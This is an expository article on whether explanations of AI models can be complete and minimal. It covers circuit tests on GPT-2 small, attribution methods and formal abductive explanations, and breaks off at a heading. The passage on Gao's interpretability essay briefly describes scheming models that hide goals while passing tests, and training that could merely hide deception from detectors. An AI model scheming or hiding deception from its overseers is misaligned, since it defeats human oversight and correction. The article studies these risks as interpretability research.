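# Completeness and minimality of explanations of AI models, and why full coverage becomes infeasible as models and outputs grow

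## What it means for an explanation to be complete and minimal

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produced a particular output, or of how it behaves in general. Current models produce their outputs through billions of arithmetic steps, and researchers in explainable AI look for ways to turn those steps into something a person can use. They often require an explanation to be complete, meaning that it includes every factor relevant to the result, and minimal, meaning that it includes no factor that could be dropped. For a very small model, one can often meet both requirements. For a large language model writing a long text, the list of relevant factors may be longer than any reader would accept, and shortening it means leaving out factors that affected the result.

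### What gets explained, and in terms of what

A loan applicant may want to know why a model rejected one application, which requires a local explanation, one that concerns a single input and its output. A developer may want an explanation of a particular behaviour, such as how a language model continues a phrase it has processed before, on every input where that behaviour occurs. An auditor may want a global explanation, which concerns the model's behaviour on all inputs.

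Explanations can also cite different kinds of factors. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish parts of the input, internal components of the model, and training examples. They point out that the methods for all three work in much the same way, by removing or slightly changing something and measuring the effect on the output. For example, one could explain why a filter marked an email as spam by citing two words in the email, a group of neurons, or a few thousand old spam messages in the training set, and all of these explanations could be right. Completeness is therefore always relative to a chosen kind of factor, since an explanation can list every word that affected the output without mentioning any neurons.

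Most of the difficult cases involve language models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how they work. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately, and both add their results to that vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Sometimes a small subset of the model's components and connections, which researchers call a circuit, accounts for a recognisable behaviour. For example, if a surname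 has already appeared in a text, one attention head can record which token followed its first syllable, and another can use that record to complete the name when the syllable appears again.

### Completeness, minimality and faithfulness come apart

A third property, faithfulness, requires an explanation to match what the model does, not just sound plausible. None of the three properties implies either of the others. Suppose a credit model refuses a loan because of the applicant's high debt, despite a good income, and does not use the applicant's name. The explanation "Debt, income and name all counted against the applicant" is complete because it includes both relevant factors, but it is not minimal because it includes the name, and it is not faithful because the income counted in the applicant's favor. "The high debt helped" is minimal because it mentions only one relevant factor, but it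 omits the income and is false. "The debt counted against the applicant and the name made no difference" is faithful, but it is not complete because it omits the income, and it is not minimal because it mentions the name.

Researchers do not always distinguish an incomplete explanation from one that misdescribes the model's computation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, examined a common test of chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The tester adds a hint to the question, such as that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful. On three small open models, at least 80% of the switched answers failed the test. Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a factor makes the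 reasoning incomplete, which is a different fault from misdescribing the computation. As evidence, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers that had failed the hint test, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

They also drew repeated samples. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in metadata or in black squares beside an option, extra attempts made little difference. The distinction is sound, but the evidence that these omissions are mere brevity is good only for the professor hint, and strong only for one model.

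Minimality and faithfulness can also vary independently. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain a prediction by editing the input so that the prediction would flip. It measured faithfulness as the share of edits that flipped the prediction, and minimality as how close the edited text was to the original. Larger models flipped their own predictions much more reliably (a correlation of 0.87 with model size), while the edits stayed close to the original text at every size.

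### A worked example

Take a model with three yes-or-no inputs. It approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (a) and low debt (b), or if the applicant has a guarantor (c):

f = (a AND b) OR c

An applicant arrives with all three, so a = b = c = 1 and the output is 1. Why?

A set of factors is sufficient if holding it fixed keeps the output the same whatever values the other factors take. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) write this as a condition on every possible input x, where v is the actual input and S is the set: if x agrees with v on all factors in S, then f(x) = f(v). The set {c} is sufficient because a guarantor secures the loan whatever the income and debt. The set {a, b} is also sufficient, but neither a nor b is sufficient alone, since the output falls to 0 when the other two inputs are 0. Both {c} and {a, b} are therefore subset-minimal,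 meaning that no proper subset of them is sufficient. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) reserves the term "minimum-size" for a sufficient set with the fewest factors, which here is {c}.

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a factor as relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. By that definition, a, b and c are all relevant and none is necessary. If the model had also received the applicant's name, the name would be irrelevant. The smallest sufficient explanation is {c}, and the complete one is {a, b, c}.

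| Explanation | Guarantees the output? | Could a factor go without losing the guarantee? | Every relevant factor? | Output if these factors become 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {c} | yes | no | no | 1 |
| {a, b} | yes | no | no | 1 |
| {a, c} | yes | yes, a | no | 0 |
| {a, b, c} | yes | yes, any one | yes | 0 |

Whether an explanation is minimal depends on what it has to do. If it has to list every relevant factor, {a, b, c} is both complete and minimal. If it only has to guarantee the output, one of the three factors is enough and the other two are unnecessary. Much of the disagreement in this field is about what purpose a factor must serve to be included.

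The example also shows that removing one factor at a time can miss factors that matter. Changing any one of a, b or c to 0 leaves the output at 1, because a second route to approval remains open. A tester who removed only single factors would conclude that none of the three mattered. Zhang and colleagues also note that removing factors singly misses effects they have only in combination.

A stricter procedure can also accept a flawed explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures faithfulness with two tests, following a 2020 proposal by DeYoung and colleagues. One test keeps only the most important parts of the input and checks that the prediction stays the same. The other deletes those parts and checks that the prediction changes. If deleting an input means setting it to 0, {a, c} passes both tests, even though it omits b and includes a,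 which adds nothing to the guarantee that c already gives.

### When "complete" means only that the scores add up

Attribution methods give each factor a score. In that literature "completeness" is the name of a different and much weaker property, and the shared word causes a good deal of confusion. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method called Integrated Gradients, which compares the actual input x with a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from baseline to input, measures at each point how strongly the output F responds to factor i, and accumulates the result:

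score of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Sundararajan and colleagues' completeness axiom requires the attribution scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in the model's output from baseline to input. They present it as a sanity check that the accounting is "somewhat comprehensive". It is useful where the size of the output matters, as with an insurance premium. It does not require the scores to show how the model combined its inputs.

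Two different mechanisms can produce identical scores that are both "complete". Suppose F is the product x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, and each input scores ½. If F is instead the average of x₁ and x₂, the change in output and the scores are the same. But setting one input back to zero reduces the product to 0 and the average to ½.

The loan model has a similar problem. Its logic can be written as ab + c − abc, which gives the same outputs for zeros and ones. Starting from all zeros, Integrated Gradients assigns 1/6 to a, 1/6 to b and 2/3 to c, which add up to 1. Someone who read these numbers as shares would expect the output to fall by two thirds without the guarantor, but it stays at 1. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant who has only a guarantor, the output is already 1, so every score is zero and the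 scores still add up to the change in output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that none is free of assumptions of this kind, and want researchers to report them alongside the scores.

An input that affects the output can still score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the entire change in output and x₂ with none, although setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The Shapley method, which averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, gives each ½. Both answers satisfy the completeness axiom, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them "somewhat subjective". They also acknowledge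 that they do not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attribution methods which are complete in this sense and also linear can fail to do better than random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves. Linear means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their separate scores. The result covers Integrated Gradients and the popular Shapley tool SHAP, and it holds for model classes as rich as neural networks, but it doesn't show that these methods always fail. Marques-Silva and Huang also criticize Shapley scores because they can rank an irrelevant factor above a relevant one.

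DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, uses "complete" in yet another sense. It calls an explanation complete when it is a sufficient reason for the output, so the output can be predicted from the explanation alone. By that standard {c} is complete. From here on, completeness means including every relevant factor.

### Why growth makes the requirement harder to meet

*Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for AI that produces text, images or other content, states that an explanation should contain all the factors relevant to a prediction and no others. It adds that complete coverage becomes "less feasible" as outputs, data and models grow, and suggests personalised, interactive explanations as a possible way forward. The claim about feasibility takes up one sentence in a list of desirable properties and is not supported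 by any measurement. The reasons for it are easy to reconstruct, though, and they differ for outputs, data and models.

Longer outputs contain more to explain. A classifier that accepts or rejects makes one decision, worth one bit of information, while Schneider puts a generated image at millions of bits. Long text replies can now carry that much information too. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* reports that the model, which Alibaba launched in November 2026, can write up to 131,072 tokens in one reply, and twice that when it reasons first. If its vocabulary holds about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, and a 131,072-token reply carries at most a little over two million bits. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has an output limit of a million tokens.

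As training data grows, so does the number of examples that might have mattered. According to Tramel (2026), in *synthetic pretraining tracker*, Databricks trained its DBRX model, released in March 2024, on 12 trillion tokens, while Nemotron 3 Super was trained on 25 trillion. The direct way to find out whether one example mattered is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, checking every document in Nemotron's data this way would take 25 billion training runs and would still miss documents that matter only in combination. Zhang and colleagues describe approximations that avoid retraining but rely on mathematical assumptions that large networks do not strictly meet.

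Models have grown faster than either data set. The largest model with a disclosed size in Tramel's list for March 2024 is xAI's Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion, about nine times as many. Schneider's claim needs a qualification here, because many large models are now sparse, meaning they route each token through a small part of the network. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 71 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. Alibaba says this is a quarter fewer than in the previous model of the same total size. An explanation of a single token may therefore have fewer components to cover than the total parameter count suggests. An explanation of a long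 reply may have many more to cover, since different tokens can take different routes.

Researchers disagree about what an explanation should provide under these conditions. Mechanistic interpretability researchers reverse-engineer networks component by component and test the circuits they find for missing parts. They want an explanation to include everything the model used. Researchers in formal explainability, including Marques-Silva and Huang, want a set of factors that provably guarantees the result, and ideally the smallest such set. Others, including Schneider, want an explanation to include only what suits a particular purpose and person, and to let the reader ask for more.

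## The view that an explanation should include everything the model used

Researchers who want an explanation to include everything the model used worry that a shorter one might leave out something important. Omitting a component is harmless only if it made no difference, and it is hard to be sure of that without examining it. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wants researchers to "fully understand how neural networks work", defends this view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

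Gao's main argument is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A scheming model, which pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate, may answer every test question as an honest model would. Gao compares testers who study only behaviour to programmers who look for a bug by printing a few values at a time. Programmers who switch to a debugger, which lets them inspect the running program, often discover false assumptions they hadn't noticed making. Gao also expects future models to differ greatly from current ones. Developers who understand why a safety method works can judge whether it will still work on them. Without that understanding, Gao writes, "you really have no idea when it might suddenly stop working".

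A commenter on the essay makes a related point about hidden reasoning. If a developer trains a model until an internal sign of deception disappears, the training may have removed the deception or made it harder to detect. The commenter thinks an account of the whole mechanism might be harder to evade, because the developer could correct the fault at its source. That is plausible, but it can't yet be tested on a large model because nobody has such an account of one.

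*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a detailed account can predict rare failures. The researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero (about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models). The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. In one task, the model had to close a list with one bracket, or two if the list was nested inside another. One attention head averaged a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and another checked whether the average was high enough to call for two closing brackets.

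An average of this kind falls as a list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also got the model to close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment above the list. Someone who tested the model only on short, tidy lists would have had no reason to expect either failure. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the leading models.

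### How to test whether a circuit is complete

The usual criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, continues sentences that mention one name twice and another once. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary, which appears only once. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, then converts these scores to probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's raw score from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

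To test a circuit, they disabled every attention head outside it and measured the difference again. Setting a head's output to zero gave erratic results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's usual level of activity. They therefore replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This replacement, called ablation, preserved information about grammar but removed information about which name appeared twice.

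Let F(C) be the average performance when only circuit C runs, let M be the whole model, and let C∖K be the circuit without the components in K. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. On its own, the circuit should perform about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C. Removing the same components from the circuit and from the whole model should leave both performing about equally well.
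- Minimality: for every component v in C, there should be some K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every component should make a difference in at least one situation.

A toy case shows why the completeness criterion is needed. In it, a model runs two identical circuits and combines their results with OR. Either circuit is enough, so an explanation that includes only one is faithful, although the model uses both. If that circuit is removed from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, but the model still works through the other circuit. The large gap in performance reveals the omission. An explanation with both circuits also passes the minimality test, because each is needed once the other is removed.

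The loan model, (a AND b) OR c, has a similar structure. Suppose again that the applicant has income, low debt and a guarantor, that ablation sets a factor to 0, and that the model also receives a name (n), which it ignores. Four possible explanations then fare as follows:

| Circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c} | yes | no: without c, the model still approves through a and b | yes |
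| {a, b} | yes | no: without a, the model still approves through c | yes |
| {a, b, c} | yes | yes | yes |
| {a, b, c, n} | yes | yes | no: removing n never changes the result |

By this standard, {a, b, c} is minimal even though c alone would guarantee approval, because the standard excludes only components that never matter. Researchers in formal explainability use stricter definitions.

### The results on GPT-2 small

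Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that John has appeared twice. Others use this to steer a group called the name movers away from John, so that they copy Mary to the output. Two other heads lower the score of the name that the name movers copy. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. A list of the heads that favoured Mary would leave these two out.

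The circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance, and every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original score in some situation. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same role, and found only small gaps between the circuit and the model. They then used a greedy search, which builds a subset one component at a time, choosing each to widen the gap. This search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score, so the circuit fails the completeness test that Wang and colleagues designed. The subsets mostly mixed heads with different roles, which made it hard to tell what the circuit was missing.

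Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, without the two opposing heads or the backup heads described below. Its performance was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to add the missing heads. Only the completeness tests showed a problem with the smaller circuit. Testing random subsets and whole groups was enough to reveal large gaps in it, while the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

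Even a perfect result would have been complete only for attention heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the feed-forward blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, but they left studying the role of those blocks to later work.

The circuit was still informative enough to suggest a way to make the model fail. Because the model relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the other name as well. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that mentioned the already repeated name a third time had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of repeating the other name without knowing the circuit.

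### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three main name movers at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the right name to the output began to do so. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Only four of the eight had behaved much like the main heads beforehand. The backup behavior may come from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it does not depend too much on any one of them.

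Backup heads are probably the best evidence that explanations should be complete. An explanation that mentions only the main heads describes the model's normal operation fairly well. But someone who relied on it to switch the behaviour off would fail, and if the behaviour were dangerous, they might wrongly believe they had made the model safe.

Backups also distort measurements of importance. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) replaced the activity of each group of heads with its activity on a different prompt. This reduced the model's performance by 0.14 for the main name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which made the backups seem more important. The main heads scored low because others compensated for their loss. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues prevented this by holding later components at their original values, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups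 0.60.

They compare the problem to a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Two people throw rocks at a bottle, and the rock that arrives first breaks it. The other rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so a test that removes only the successful throw shows no effect. Their correction does not always help. When they held all later components fixed during their search for circuits, the results got worse on GPT-2 small and the larger Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits became more specific to their tasks but less faithful.

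### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why search methods miss backups by treating the connections in a circuit as inputs to three kinds of gate. An AND gate is active only if all its inputs are active, an OR gate is active if at least one is, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. Ordinary network arithmetic can produce all three. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs that each add 1 when active, and it outputs the total minus 1 but never less than 0. It outputs 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise, so it acts as an AND gate.

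Researchers can test a connection in two ways. They can run the model normally and remove the connection's activity, replacing it with the activity from an altered prompt, such as one in which the second "John" has become "Alice". Or they can run the model on the altered prompt and restore the connection's normal activity. For a gate with two inputs, the results are:

| Gate | Output when one input is removed from a normal run | Output when one input is restored to an altered run | Tests that find the inputs |
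|---|---|---|---|
| AND | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 | removal |
| OR | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 | restoration |
| ADDER | falls from 2 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 | both |

Most search methods only remove activity, so they cannot find complete OR gates. Methods that remove connections one after another, without putting them back, find one input of each OR gate, because the last input left becomes indispensable. Which input they find depends on the order of the search. Methods that estimate the effect of each connection separately find none of the inputs.

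Chen and colleagues therefore combine both tests. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only removal reveals it, to an OR gate if only restoration reveals it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. This sorting works well only if the two tests find about the same number of connections. If one finds many more, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong category.

Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on GPT-2 small, using three tasks and three existing search methods. Removing the circuits it found hurt the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by the ordinary search. Repeated searches from different random starting points also produced more similar circuits. In the circuit for choosing the right name, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, as one would expect of backups, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different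 roles. However, the combined circuits were no more faithful than the ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

Their analysis also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. In the loan model, the AND gate for income and debt feeds into an OR gate instead. Removing any one factor from the approved application does not change the decision. Restoring one factor at a time to an applicant who has none identifies only the guarantor, so testing single factors in both directions would still miss income and debt.

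Chen and colleagues did not use Wang and colleagues' completeness test either, citing concerns that a small sample of subsets gives unreliable results. Instead, they removed the whole circuit from the model and measured how far performance fell. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) use versions of this test, which takes much less compute than searching through subsets.

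The removal test is also weaker than the original completeness test. In the loan model, the set {a, c} passes both the faithfulness test and the removal test, even though it omits b. The original completeness test exposes the omission because, without c, the circuit has only a and rejects the applicant, while the whole model still approves through a and b. Chen and colleagues prove that a circuit needs only one input of each AND gate to do as well as possible on the removal test, so a circuit that passes may still lack parts that the model used.

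### Do the scores depend on the ablation?

Critics object that these scores depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, used different forms of ablation to retest Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had originally scored 87%. When they disabled individual connections instead of whole heads, keeping to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues think this form of ablation best represents the original hypothesis.

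Disabling components at every token position lowered the scores, and so did using activity from one altered prompt instead of an average. The number of sentences in the average also affected the scores. Miller and colleagues suggest that with another method, Wang and colleagues might have been less confident in their circuit or chosen different connections.

Miller and colleagues supply much of the reply themselves, arguing that the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Replacing activity with its average over similar sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to account for which name it is. Setting activity to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name. The two scores measure different things, so one would expect them to differ.

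Miller and colleagues tested this argument on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Earlier work had found that three search methods failed to recover these circuits fully. In one model, the supposedly correct circuit included a connection whose only useful information was the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so swapping activity between inputs preserves this information, but setting the activity to zero destroys it. The search methods swapped activity, while the supposedly correct circuit had been defined by setting it to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

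Some findings hold under several kinds of ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that could infer from examples that it should add one to every sum. Disabling certain attention heads reduced its accuracy on this task to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values chosen for each problem gave the same result.

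The reply is convincing about the choice of reference value, but it does not explain everything Miller and colleagues found. Even with the same task and the same ablation, scores varied widely from one prompt to another, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The average score can therefore be respectable even when the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts.

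An ablation that erases more information is better for anyone who wants a complete explanation, because the circuit then has to include more of the model. Gao and colleagues, for example, replace activity with its average over the whole training distribution. In one of their tasks, the model must recall whether a variable contains a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activity between them preserves the name. The search then misses the components that copy it. Averaging over the training distribution erases the name, so the circuit has to include those components. Setting activity to zero would erase even more, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model.

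### How far researchers are from a full account

Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces the activity of each component that the explanation treats as irrelevant with any value the component takes in normal use, not just its average. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Neither change should hurt performance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass. In the essay, Gao writes that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, and that researchers have to measure progress with weaker tests.

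In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases for anyone who aims to understand models fully. It contains models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which ARC trained on algorithmic tasks. Although these models are small, ARC does not think the field is close to fully understanding them. ARC suggests that researchers will probably need to find it easy to understand models with a few hundred parameters before they can fully understand models with billions.

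Another commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal is attainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter used to be more optimistic about finding good approximate arguments, but came to think that backup and opposing attention heads make this difficult in practice. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that the research's potential benefit is large enough to justify the risk.

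## The view that an explanation should be the smallest set that guarantees the result

Researchers in formal explainability require that the factors in an explanation together provably guarantee the output, and that none of them is superfluous. They accept that such an explanation may leave out much of what the model used. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva helped to found the field with *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), in which they translated a model into logical constraints so that a computer could prove which factors guarantee an output. They also wanted explanations to be small, because people find small ones easier to understand.

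The argument for requiring proof rests largely on the failures of methods that don't provide it. Izza, Huang and colleagues point out in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) that a popular method may explain a refused loan with a list of factors that also fits approved applications. Such a list doesn't tell the applicant why the loan was refused.

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example of a model with three factors, where the actual value of the first fixes the output at ½ whatever the other two are. The exact Shapley scores are 0 for the first factor, −0.0625 for the second and −0.25 for the third. The last two get nonzero scores because they affect the output when the first factor has a different value. Someone who used these scores to find out what fixed this output would pick the wrong factors. Marques-Silva considers methods without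 guarantees problematic at best in high-risk settings.

### "Why?" and "why not?"

An abductive explanation answers "Why this output?" with a subset-minimal sufficient set, meaning that its factors guarantee the output and no proper subset of them does. A contrastive explanation answers "Why not a different output?" with a subset-minimal set of factors that can change the output when everything else stays the same. If v is the actual input, the factors in a set S can change the output when some input x has f(x) ≠ f(v) and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside S.

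In the loan model, where income (a) and low debt (b), or a guarantor (c), secure approval, the abductive explanations for the applicant with all three are {c} and {a, b}. One can find the contrastive ones by checking which changes could lead to a refusal:

| Factors free to change | Can the model refuse? | Contrastive explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b} or {a, b} | no, because of c | no |
| {c} | no, because of a and b | no |
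| {a, c} | yes | yes |
| {b, c} | yes | yes |
| {a, b, c} | yes | no, because {a, c} is enough |

Either kind of explanation can be derived from the other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if no proper subset is also a hitting set. Marques-Silva explains that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. Here, the contrastive explanations {a, c} and {b, c} both contain c, so {c} hits both. A hitting set without c needs a for the first and b for the second, which gives {a, b}. Conversely, a set that hits both abductive explanations, {c} and {a, b}, must contain c and either a or b, which gives {a, c} and {b, c}.

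The rule holds because a sufficient set must share at least one factor with every contrastive explanation. If it shared none with some contrastive explanation, changing the factors in that explanation could change the output while the sufficient set stayed fixed, so the set would not guarantee the output. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, changing some factors outside it alters the output, and those factors include a contrastive explanation that has no factor in common with the set.

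Contrastive explanations are often more useful to someone who has been refused. Suppose an applicant has a steady income but high debt (b) and no guarantor (c). The abductive explanation is {b, c}, since the two together guarantee refusal. The contrastive explanations are {b} and {c}, since the applicant could reverse the refusal by either reducing the debt or finding a guarantor.

The same factors are also relevant to both kinds. Marques-Silva notes that a factor belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. For the approved applicant, combining all the explanations of either kind gives {a, b, c}, the complete explanation. Formal explainability can therefore express completeness, but a single minimal explanation is usually incomplete.

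### The deletion algorithm

Checking every set of factors is easy with three factors and hopeless with hundreds. Ignatiev and colleagues use a simple algorithm that finds one abductive explanation:

1. Fix every factor at its actual value.
2. Choose a factor and let it take any value.
3. Ask a verifier, a program that can reason about all possible inputs, whether the factors that are still fixed guarantee the output.
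4. If they do, drop the chosen factor for good. If they do not, fix it again and keep it.
5. Repeat until every factor has had its turn.

For the approved applicant, testing the factors in alphabetical order gives:

| Factor tested | Factors still fixed | Can the output be 0? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | no | drop a |
| b | c | no | drop b |
| c | none | yes, if a = b = c = 0 | keep c |

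The result is {c}. If the algorithm starts with c instead, it drops c because a and b still guarantee approval. It then has to keep both a and b, so the result is {a, b}, which is not the smallest explanation.

The deletion algorithm leaves dropped factors free while it tests the others, so it avoids the mistake of single-factor tests, which would find that none of the three matters. One pass is enough because fixing extra factors can never undo a guarantee. A factor that is needed while many others are fixed is therefore still needed after some of those are freed.

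The verifier checks all inputs together rather than one by one. For a neural network, Ignatiev and colleagues write each layer as a set of linear constraints, with extra variables that record which units are active. They then add constraints that hold the fixed factors at their values and require a different output. If these constraints have no solution, no input can break the guarantee. The algorithm needs one such check per factor, which is manageable if each check is quick. Checks are quick for decision trees, but Marques-Silva acknowledges that medium and large neural networks have been a challenge since the field's early days.

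Ignatiev and colleagues find a smallest explanation with a second algorithm, which also relies on hitting sets. It picks a set of factors, and the verifier checks whether they guarantee the output. If they don't, the verifier returns a counterexample, and every later set must include at least one of the factors that the counterexample changed. Each set is as small as the counterexamples so far allow. In the loan model, the algorithm might try the empty set, then {a}, {b} and finally {c}. The first set that passes is a smallest explanation, but finding it can take exponentially many checks.

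### Which inputs should the guarantee cover?

One way to make proofs easier is to cover fewer inputs. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains image classifiers by testing whether each pixel can be dropped from the explanation. The proofs cover only small changes to the dropped pixels. An explanation of a traffic sign might guarantee that slight noise in the background won't change the classification, but it doesn't guarantee the same for a different background.

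Wu and colleagues first test the pixels that seem least likely to matter, which makes the explanations smaller. They save time by testing pixels in batches. When they check whether the prediction could change to another class, they start with the most likely alternatives, since finding one that is possible ends the check. Compared with an earlier version of their system, these improvements reduced the size of explanations by 38% on a set of German traffic signs and the computing time by 90% on handwritten digits. The number of pixels in an explanation also helped them detect wrong classifications and images unlike the training data.

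Marques-Silva sees explanations limited to nearby inputs as a way to apply formal methods to more complex networks. Finding one requires the same kind of proof as showing that small changes to an image cannot fool a classifier, so researchers can use existing verifiers. But the guarantee covers only those nearby inputs, so it is much weaker than the one in the loan model.

The original definition has the opposite problem, because it covers inputs that could never occur. Suppose a model closes a road if it is raining or the road surface is wet. On a dry day, the explanation for keeping the road open must mention both the lack of rain and the dry surface, because the model would close a dry road in the rain. If one excludes this impossible case, the dry surface alone is enough.

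But excluding impossible inputs can also make an irrelevant factor look like an explanation. Suppose a second model ignores its rain sensor and closes the road exactly when the surface is wet. Since rain always makes the road wet, "it is raining" guarantees closure for every possible input. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such explanations superfluous. They propose discarding an explanation if another one covers all the same possible cases and more. "The road is wet" replaces "it is raining" because it covers every rainy day and also days when the road is wet for other reasons.

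Their rule gives the right answer here, but finding explanations that satisfy it is much harder. The example also shows a weakness in requiring only a guarantee, because when factors depend on one another, a factor can guarantee the output even if the model did not use it.

### Probabilistic explanations

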